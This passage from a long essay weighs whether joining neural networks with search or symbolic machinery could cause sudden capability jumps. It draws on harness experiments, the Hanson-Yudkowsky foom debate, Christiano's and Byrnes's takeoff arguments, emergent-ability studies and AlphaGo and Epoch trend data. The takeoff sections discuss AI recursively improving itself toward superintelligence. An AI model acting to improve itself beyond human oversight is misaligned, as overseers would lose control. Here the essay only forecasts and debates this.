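| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Some of this improvement may come from higher accuracy on single problems rather than skill at composing. If a model solved each problem independently, raising its accuracy on single problems from 74% to 89% would raise its accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

Training on the parts alone works much less well. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on individual skills was not always enough for tasks that combined them, although practice on the combined tasks did improve the individual skills.

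*Select and Improve* (2026) found a further condition when it used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems. The models improved a great deal if they had earlier imitated some two-part worked examples, and not at all if they had imitated only single problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the starting tasks differed in difficulty. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur, and a model that has never combined two steps may sometimes solve f(g(x)) by chance but almost never a chain of five.

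Generalisation depends on a problem's structure as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 8, 6, 5 and 2 and a target of 24, one solution is (8 − 5) × (6 + 2) and another is 8 × (6 − (5 − 2)). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training, and expressions with shapes that were not in the training data. They learned balanced shapes like the first solution earlier than deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right, like the second. This may be because a model writing from left to right has to write the 8 before it has worked out the rest.

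The results of these experiments largely match those of Redhardt and colleagues on small networks, where coverage of combinations mattered more than practice on the parts. All the models needed a symbolic program to check their answers during training, but none needed one to answer once trained.

### Marcus on agents and their harnesses

Most people now use language models through products that can run programs, search files and call other software. A model that chooses and carries out a series of these actions is called an agent. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write and edit software this way.

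In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's harness, about 512,000 lines in almost 2,000 files according to *SDAD* (2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus took the code as proof that the product is neuro-symbolic. He compared one file, with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested if-then rules, to the work of symbolic AI's founders. He argued that Claude Code is better because of such rules, not scale, and that code interpreters are also neuro-symbolic because running code hands part of the work to a symbolic system.

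He went further in an interview published on 7 November 2026. According to a column on the Argentine news site Infobae, he said that AI companies had surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023 but let the public believe that they only made the models bigger. He blamed ego and the ease of raising money with a simple story. The columnist rejects the charge of concealment because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles on designing harnesses. But he found that the texts he checked never used the word "symbolic", and the companies call the work software engineering.

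The column also cites a study by researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London, who estimated that 98.4% of Claude Code's source is infrastructure. This gives Marcus's argument limited support, because the figure is a share of the harness's lines of code and excludes the model's weights. The infrastructure surrounds a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out, so the model mostly chooses the actions. A count of if-then rules has the same weakness, because any large program has thousands of them, and the count doesn't show whether they solve the user's problem or handle permissions and error messages.

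### Who writes the program

The usual reply to Marcus is that people use calculators too. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* treats a model's solvers and proof checkers the same way, and adds that people and models can both learn to do approximately, without aid, what they first did with external symbols. Its example is a general-purpose language model that recently found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. The essayist thinks that such systems probably wrote equations or even programs along the way, but the full details are not public, so we can't tell from this case what the model would have done without tools.

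The calculator comparison is right in that the model controls the interpreter. The model determines whether to use it and writes a new program each time, and the interpreter itself contains no knowledge of the task. The designers of the Tower of Hanoi robot, by contrast, supplied a planner made for one kind of problem. A model with an interpreter comes close to the general system that Marcus said he would prefer to purpose-built hybrids.

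But the comparison doesn't show whether the model or its tools do the computation. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on language models and specialised systems, and separates what a model computes in its own layers from what it "orchestrates" by writing code or calling a tool. If a model writes a program to add up a million numbers, the program is the model's own work, but the addition happens outside its layers. The score shows that the combined system works, but gives little evidence about whether the model could add the numbers reliably by itself.

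### One model with and without a harness

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same 30-billion-parameter model with several different harnesses and with none. They trained on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer.

Zhang and colleagues prefer a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long text in a code environment so that the model never has to read it all at once. For example, to count how many of several thousand questions are about places, the model can write a loop that splits the list into short batches, sends each batch to a fresh copy of a language model for labelling, and adds up the results. A list eight times as long needs more batches, but each copy still gets a short, familiar task, which the paper calls "locally in-distribution".

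The bare model often scored higher than the Recursive Language Model on the short training tasks, but it scored lower on the longer tests. The Recursive Language Model's scores on those tests stayed close to its training scores, which is an advantage in productivity. Its training also transferred between subjects. Training on one kind of labelling improved its results on spam messages, and training on matching writing styles helped it match mathematics problems.

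A harness with an interpreter but no extra copies of the model generalised well when a program could do the whole task, such as tracing paths through a graph. It did poorly when each item needed a judgement about meaning, so neither the interpreter nor the network was enough on its own.

Zhang and colleagues call these harnesses neurosymbolic. The label is fair because designers supplied the code environment and the means for the model to call copies of itself, although the model learned in training how to divide up each task. Memory also caused some of the bare model's difficulty, since the longest texts exceeded its normal input length and the researchers had to extend its position encoding to cover them.

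Simpler comparisons give similar results. Infobae reports that in 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to always answer in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. Training alone got it to 93% on the company's test, and adding a program that blocked any token outside the format brought it to 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness adapted to Gemini 4 Carbon's memory features raised the model's score from 63.9% to 99.1%, although the best score with the standard harness has reached 81.2% as models have improved.

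### Which disagreements are about words

The four places from the opening section separate the factual questions from the verbal ones.

| Where the machinery sits | What today's systems have there | What people still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| In the architecture | A general-purpose transformer, in the models whose design is public | Whether training forms dependable variables |
| Around the network when it runs | Interpreters, format rules, permission checks, calls to other copies | Whether better models will still need them |
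| In training only | Answer checkers, program tests, generated problems | Whether this counts as a success for symbols |
| Nowhere | No reasoning model whose training is described here | Little, since even R1-Zero had a checker in training |

Nobody disputes that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional code. According to the column, Marcus describes symbolic AI as "really" computer programming. By that definition every AI product is neuro-symbolic, even one that only checks a password before starting a chat. The essay on mathematical intelligence would call the same code a tool, so its author and Marcus can agree on every fact about Claude Code and still describe it differently. Marcus's 2001 claim was about what networks learn, so the code that engineers put around a network is not evidence for or against it.

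The evidence is mixed on whether better models will need less of this machinery. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, and that nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks. But *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex, which used to let the model organise the work, has since added a planning mode and fixed roles for sub-agents.

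The purpose of each piece of the harness also matters. A company that never wants its assistant to refund more than $500 will put the limit in the payment program however good the model becomes, just as it limits what its employees can spend. That rule restricts what the model is allowed to do and is unrelated to how well it composes. The loop that splits a long text into batches does make up for something the network can't yet do reliably, so this kind of code should disappear if training alone is enough. Marcus doesn't expect that, but he isn't satisfied with today's harnesses either. In November he called the additions "patches" and said the field has to start again from scratch.

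## Arguments for and against a sudden jump in capability

If today's harnesses are only patches, as Marcus says, joining networks properly to search or symbolic machinery might bring a much bigger gain than any patch has. The argument that this gain would come suddenly has four premises:

- Networks trained on general data already represent most of what a capable system needs to know about the world.
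- They lack one ingredient, such as dependable search or variables that never blur.
- That ingredient is cheap to add once somebody works out how.
- The network and the ingredient multiply each other's value.

The argument for a sudden jump depends mostly on its last premise, that the factors behind success multiply. Suppose a system's success rate on hard tasks is the quality of its ideas, 0.9, times its reliability in carrying them out, 0.05, which gives 0.045. An ingredient that raised reliability to 0.9 would raise the success rate to 0.81, eighteen times as high. If success were the average of the two numbers, the same change would raise it from 0.475 to 0.9, less than double. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* sketches the kind of world this multiplication would produce, in which a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

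Any premise of the argument for a sudden jump could be false. Networks may represent the world well only for combinations close to those in their training. Several ingredients may be missing, in which case capability stays low until the last one is added. The missing ingredient may require a lot of training, as it did for AlphaProof, which trained on about 80 million formal statements. The parts may also substitute for each other instead of multiplying each other's effects. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search.

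### Yudkowsky, Hanson and AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether one AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario called "foom". Their exchange later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky argued mainly that an AI that is good at AI research can make itself better at it, so each gain speeds up the next. He also thought that people owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to a better brain architecture. Hanson doubted that architecture matters so much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. He regarded the human advantage as a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture.

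Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had a simpler architecture than its predecessor, used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and became superhuman after three days of training. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system. It is also easy to read too much into one program. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he drew lessons from AlphaGo's first wins against a top professional, then added a note that its loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated those lessons.

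AlphaGo Zero fits the missing-ingredient argument only if the missing ingredient is the neural network rather than search. Go programs already had tree search and exact rules but lacked a good way to evaluate positions, which the neural network supplied. Today's proposal would instead add search to a network that already has the knowledge. On open-ended tasks, that network would still have to evaluate its own candidates, and good evaluation is what Go programs had lacked.

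Hanson explains in *How Different AGI Software* why progress in Go does not persuade him to expect a sudden jump in general capability. Most innovation, he argues, comes from many small advances, and large ones are rare. One innovation can transform a single product, but a nation's economy combines so many products that it grows steadily. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software with near-human ability at almost every mental task that matters economically, so it would be closer to a nation's economy than to a single product in breadth. A Go program is only as broad as an ordinary product, so a sudden gain there is not unusual.

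A reader commenting on Hanson's post gave an example from another board game, Arimaa. The winning program had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes contributed 80 points each, a few contributed 25 to 35, and the rest came from many small ones. So even in a single game, the largest change provided only about a fifth of the improvement.

Hanson's argument fails if one general method can supply most of the pieces. Language models are evidence against it, because a single architecture now translates, writes code and makes plans, which used to take separate programs. But their developers still supply many separate sets of practice problems, answer checkers and tools. Hanson does not put the chance of foom at zero, and he says a formal dataset of software innovations could change his mind if it showed that some kind of AI software advances in unusually large and general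 steps.

### Why a cruder version should come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since taken over the gradualist side, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. If the worse version is almost as useful, it will have had most of the effect before the better one arrives. By this argument, someone will probably combine a neural network with mediocre search, or with good search in a narrow field, before anyone combines one with excellent general search.

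Gradual progress could still be very fast. Christiano counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. He gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The argument for gradual progress fails when a slightly worse system is nearly useless. In a nuclear chain reaction, if each fission causes 0.99 further fissions on average, a single fission leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.01, the reaction can grow until something stops it. Yudkowsky considers chimpanzees another example, since their brains resemble ours but they build no technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas developers try to make every system as useful as they can.

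Christiano's argument also fails if nobody tries a combination until its other parts are already strong, because even a crude version could then bring a large gain. This is unlikely for search, which developers have been combining with neural networks for years in Go, geometry, ARC puzzles and theorem proving. The argument is much weaker for ideas that nobody has had yet.

### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

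In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random yet can learn to found companies and invent sciences. He expects researchers to discover a comparable algorithm, and does not think scaffolding or further training will give language models the same abilities.

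| View | What is missing | What happens to today's networks | Why progress would be sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ingredient | Search or symbolic machinery | Developers keep them and add to them | The parts multiply |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | An AI good enough at AI research | The argument does not depend on them | Each improvement speeds up the next |
| Byrnes | A brain-like learning algorithm | A new kind of AI replaces them | Little work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence |

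Byrnes rejects the first premise of the missing-ingredient argument because his AI would learn from scratch instead of building on a language model's representations. He guesses that training it to human level would take something like one gaming graphics card, and that going from clearly relevant to superintelligent would take at most 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. Self-improvement would not be necessary for this, though it could shorten the process further.

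He concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, but offers wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as exceptions. He answers Christiano's objection by arguing that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but holds it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

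Byrnes's account would fail if a need for large amounts of data or slow experiments held back progress. Readers raised other objections in the comments on his essay. One noted that several alternatives to the transformer match it without substantially beating it, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another expected AGI to be a language model with some extra parts attached, which is close to the missing-ingredient argument. Byrnes states his low estimates of computing power and his view that language models will fall short without defending them in the essay. His account is also hard to refute with evidence about today's networks, because he expects the new algorithm to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds.

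### How a task of 50 steps can become possible

Performance can rise steeply without any new machinery, because errors compound over long tasks such as Tower of Hanoi. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate from about 0.5% to about 60%, which takes the model from useless to fairly useful for a user.

Going from 90% to 99% is a bigger improvement than it looks, because it cuts errors to a tenth. If developers halved the error rate every year, success on the task would rise from 0.5% to about 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over four years. That is a fast rise, but not a capability jump as defined here, because it took years of ordinary progress. Someone who tested only the first and last models could easily mistake it for one. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that, for any score of the form xⁿ, a few widely spaced measurements make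 smooth progress look sudden.

### Composed abilities that appear suddenly

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed this during training. They used diffusion models, image generators that start with random noise and gradually remove it. Each image showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small, which gives eight combinations. The models trained on four combinations and were then asked to draw the other four. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that a drawing had the right shape, colour and size, and its score was the product of these probabilities.

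A model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but drew almost everything in red, the more common colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth, it began to use blue in new combinations that differed from a training combination in one attribute. The ability to draw a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two attributes, appeared suddenly around the fortieth pass.

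Low accuracy on colour kept the score low. Suppose that a model gets shape and size right with probability 0.95 each, and colour with probability 0.1. If colour then rises to 0.95, the product of the three probabilities rises from 0.09 to 0.86, while their average rises only from 0.67 to 0.95. In Okawa and colleagues' data, the product likewise improved suddenly, while an additive score appeared to improve smoothly.

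They also give a simple model of the process. If a network has probability p of learning each basic ability at every training step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all n of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, the results for one ability and for a task that needs ten are:

| Training steps | One ability | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |
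| 30 | 96% | 65% |
| 40 | 99% | 86% |

The training a task needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities it combines. For an even chance of success, the network needs 7 training steps for one ability, 26 for ten and 48 for a hundred. Tasks that combine many abilities should therefore become possible fairly soon after simpler ones, and Okawa and colleagues expect an "explosion of capabilities" once a model has learned enough of the individual abilities.

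These experiments support the premise that skill at a combined task is the product of skill at its parts. But the network learned the missing part, the ability to change colour, from examples without added machinery. Learning the parts was also not always enough to combine them correctly. With a less helpful choice of four training combinations, the model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and further training did not fix this. A test on photographs of faces only partly reproduced the pattern, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models.

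### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to what looked like sudden gains in large language models. They called an ability emergent if models perform at chance level up to some scale and then do much better (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Multi-step reasoning is one example.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token, so on long answers it behaves like the 50-step task. When they used continuous scores, progress was mostly smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three researchers still accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

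Later researchers have looked for jumps that remain on continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice exam questions to test models during training. Besides accuracy, it measured two continuous scores, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options. All three measures began to improve only once the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a threshold.

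*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which continuous scores do not remove the jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also questions a statistic that earlier researchers used to detect emergence, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its threshold even though the last step looks like a jump.

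Chance may account for some jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks on addition from different random seeds and tested them on longer numbers. The results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous score based on each answer's worst token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measurements of a small transformer changed abruptly together, and attributes this to a real internal reorganisation.

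Scoring therefore explains many reported jumps but probably not all of them. Exact match is the score that matters to someone who needs a whole proof or a working program, even though a continuous score is better for forecasting. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. Neither side's evidence gives much support to the argument that neural networks lack a necessary ingredient, because the networks in these studies improved through training or scale, without added search or symbolic machinery.

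### What each account predicts

A steep rise in success on a single task is consistent with every account, so it is poor evidence for any of them. Measuring the network's accuracy on each step helps to tell them apart. If developers add search or symbolic machinery that was missing, success on the whole task should jump even though the network has not changed. If the network is instead learning the individual steps, its accuracy on them should improve steadily before success on the whole task rises steeply.

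An average over many tasks is more informative. The table gives the success rates for three tasks of different lengths, when every step must succeed:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 52.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% | 85.1% |

Performance rises steeply on both the 50-step and 500-step tasks, but at different times, so the average gains about the same amount with each tenfold cut in errors. The average should also rise steadily if Hanson's and Christiano's arguments are right, because different pieces or cruder versions help with different tasks. Adding a general missing ingredient would instead improve performance on many tasks at once. But a jump in the average would not be conclusive evidence of a missing ingredient, because a network could also learn a part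 that many tasks share, as Okawa and colleagues' models did with colour.

Comparing systems at equal compute tests whether the added search or symbolic machinery needs little compute and whether it does more than replace training. The comparison has to count the compute used for both training and answering.

| Account | Prediction at equal compute |
|---|---|
| Missing ingredient | The hybrid is far ahead, even if the plain network gets extra training equal to the cost of the search |
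| Many pieces, or cruder versions first | Each addition gives a modest lead over the previous system |
| Parts learned in training | Steep rises appear as compute grows, but adding machinery gives no large lead |
| Byrnes | The new algorithm is far ahead of language models, with or without search added to them |

Training runs with the same setup can produce networks that perform very differently, so a fair comparison also needs several runs of each system. Otherwise, a good result due to chance could be mistaken for the effect of an added component.

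## What the record of past progress shows about jumps

If a new combination of techniques has ever moved a field years ahead in one step, the jump should be visible in measurements from before and after it. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for such jumps in the history of technology.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a sudden gain by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and has now reached 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it came 95 years early. A gain that comes 10 to 100 years early is a moderate discontinuity, and one that comes 100 or more years early is a large one. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if its researchers judge that no plausible continuation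 of the earlier trend would have reached the new value.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities in twelve of the trends. On average, these discontinuities supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

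The size of a jump depends heavily on what one measures. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of earlier explosives in energy per unit of weight, but they may not have been ahead in energy per dollar. Of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 13 had a jump of at least ten years. Of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, only two had a jump of that size, and neither was large. The assumed trend matters too. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that fits earlier warships better.

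Some jumps came when steady progress crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of aeroplanes, which had been getting faster since 1903 but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The plane that did so in 1919 was around four times as fast as the best liners. A task of 50 steps that must all succeed has a similar threshold. Other jumps began a faster trend. A superconductor discovered in 1987 raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41.

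The investigation found nothing so dramatic in its two AI cases. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped to start the deep learning boom, was not ten years ahead of the trend, although the contest had only two earlier years of results from which to judge that trend. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies only one notable gain, a four-year jump in 2008.

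### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, is a stronger candidate for a jump. In October 2015 it beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that people had expected this to take at least another decade. AlphaGo also won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

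The strongest of those programs already used Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo added two large neural networks, a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that judged positions. It also kept the older method of judging a position by quickly playing it out to the end. Silver and colleagues rated versions of the program with some of these parts removed, all on the same machine:

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
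|---|---|
| Search with playouts, neither network | 1,457 |
| Policy network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts and value network | 2,077 |
| Search with both networks, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Search with playouts and policy network | 2,416 |
| Full program | 2,890 |

Crazy Stone, the best rival program, was rated 1,929. AlphaGo's search without the networks was weaker than that, and so was its policy network without search, but the full program was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone. The argument for a sudden jump depends on this multiplying effect. The effect did not last, as further advances in training brought AlphaGo Zero's network without search close to the strength of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

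AlphaGo also had more hardware than its rivals. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, points out that Crazy Stone used no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks quickly. AlphaGo's rating varied with the number it used:

| GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 2,738 |
| 8 | 2,890 |
| 280, across many machines | 3,168 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by about 250 points, a quarter of its lead with eight GPUs. This somewhat understates the program's strength, because it had two seconds per move in the hardware tests and five in the tournament. The other three quarters of the lead depended on the method as well as the hardware, since a program without neural networks would have had little use for the GPUs.

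Something similar had happened earlier with search. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Then an efficient form of tree search let programs use the extra power, and they began to improve again. Search was what computer Go lacked in 2006, but programs still took another nine years to reach professional level.

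Effort also contributed to AlphaGo's lead. Its team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program, darkforest, had one or two. Brundage notes that darkforest still rose by two or three amateur grades within a few months, and that an experimental version of Zen, another program, reportedly improved by adding neural networks. So other developers were already combining networks with search, but AlphaGo's developers had far more people and computing power.

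AI Impacts does not say how many years of progress AlphaGo's lead represented, but we can estimate it roughly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Beginners rank at 30 kyu, and Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan by 2015. That is 35 grades in 28 years, or at most 1.25 a year. One grade is about 230 Elo points, so AlphaGo's lead of 961 points was about four grades, or more than three years of progress. The version that played Fan Hui, which ran on many machines and was rated 3,140, had a lead of just over four years.

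This is a capability jump as defined here, though well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The estimate depends on a long-run average, and Brundage reports that progress had slowed in the years before the match, so AlphaGo would be further ahead of the more recent trend. But the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years. Brundage calculates that he was off by only one year. The experts who expected another decade seem to have relied more on intuition than on the measured trend.

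### Reasoning models on Epoch's index

Go is a single game, so a large gain there may say little about general ability. The closest general case began in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the record scores in Epoch AI's 2026 data:

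| Release | Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or 3.0 points a year. (GPT-4 scores 125.8 in an earlier edition of the index, which makes the rate 3.3.) Less than three months later, o1-mini raised the record by another 6.6 points. At 3.0 points a year, that gain would have taken 2.2 years, so it came about 2 years early. By December, six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 had brought the total gain over that model to 12.7 points. That would have taken 4.2 years at the earlier rate, so it came about 3.7 years early.

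The earlier rate is very uncertain, however. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, the rate before the reasoning models was about 7 points a year, and if it was at the top, there had been no progress at all. The 15 months after GPT-4 also seem to have been unusually slow. In the earlier edition, GPT-4 was about 7 points above GPT-3.5, which came out a year before it. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found a rate of about 8 points a year up to April 2024, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also calculates a rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, using releases up to February 2025. The choice of rate makes a large difference:

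| Earlier rate | Years early, o1-mini | Years early, o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 6 points a year, non-reasoning models | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 points a year, late 2021 to April 2024 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The last two rates are probably the better guides because they are based on more models. By those rates, o1 appears to have been one to two years ahead of the trend, close to the smallest gain that could count as a capability jump. AI Impacts' threshold of ten years would be almost impossible to reach on this index. Even at 6 points a year, ten years of progress would be 60 points, while GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are only 36 points apart.

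Comparing models that share the same base gives another estimate of the gain. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, scored 139.7 less than a month later. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scored 5.7 points higher than the non-reasoning version from the same month. The reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about 1 point higher than the original, but the uncertainty on both scores is several points. A typical gain of around 6 points equals a year's progress at the rate of non-reasoning models, and it came from further training, without a bigger network.

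The points on the index may not be equal steps. *General capability* makes this objection by comparing the index to IQ, where the difference between 115 and 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the difference between 85 and 100. If a point is easier to gain at 140 than at 127, the gain is smaller when measured in years.

### One step or a faster trend

Since September 2024, the record on Epoch's index has risen faster than before, by about 14 points a year in close to a straight line. After a single step, progress should have returned to its earlier rate, as growth in the height of structures did after the pyramids. The change therefore resembles the one in superconductors in 1987, when a jump began a period of faster progress.

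Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted the next six months. It used four measures: the index, METR's measure of task length, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and a programming benchmark called WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not establish that there was a separate step.

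A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. On WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. Progress may have sped up less on tasks where this is not possible.

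The dates do not match exactly either. Epoch AI places a 90% acceleration of the index in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Something other than reasoning models may have started the acceleration. The early date might also be an effect of the method, because a line that can bend but not jump has to start bending before a step to reach the points after it. Epoch says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

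### Task lengths and single benchmarks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a different measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Globaia, a website that summarises such measurements, the time horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is about 15 doublings, or one about every six months.

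Such growth does not need sudden improvements in the model, because halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the horizon on tasks where every step must succeed. Epoch dates a 40% acceleration in this series to October 2024, just after the first reasoning models. A doubling that used to take seven months would then take five. This acceleration is smaller than the one on the index.

A jump would now be hard to see in METR's series, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable and the latest figure is already above that. Globaia also cites an assessment from 5 November 2026 in which METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If that is right, another acceleration may be under way, this time perhaps because AI systems are doing more of the research. But the benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and includes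 unreleased models, so outsiders cannot check it.

Scores on a single benchmark rise much more steeply than either series. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is why it combines them. The formula behind its mathematics score explains how a steep rise can come from steady progress. A model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

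where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose that every question in a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.5. A model with an ability of 145 would score 8%, and one with an ability of 155 would score 92%. At 14 points a year, progress from one to the other takes less than nine months.

The scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles fit this explanation. o3 scored 3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, yet Sol was only 14 points above o3 on Epoch's index. The two models came out almost 15 months apart, so average progress was slightly slower than usual despite the jump on the puzzles.

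### Learned search and added search

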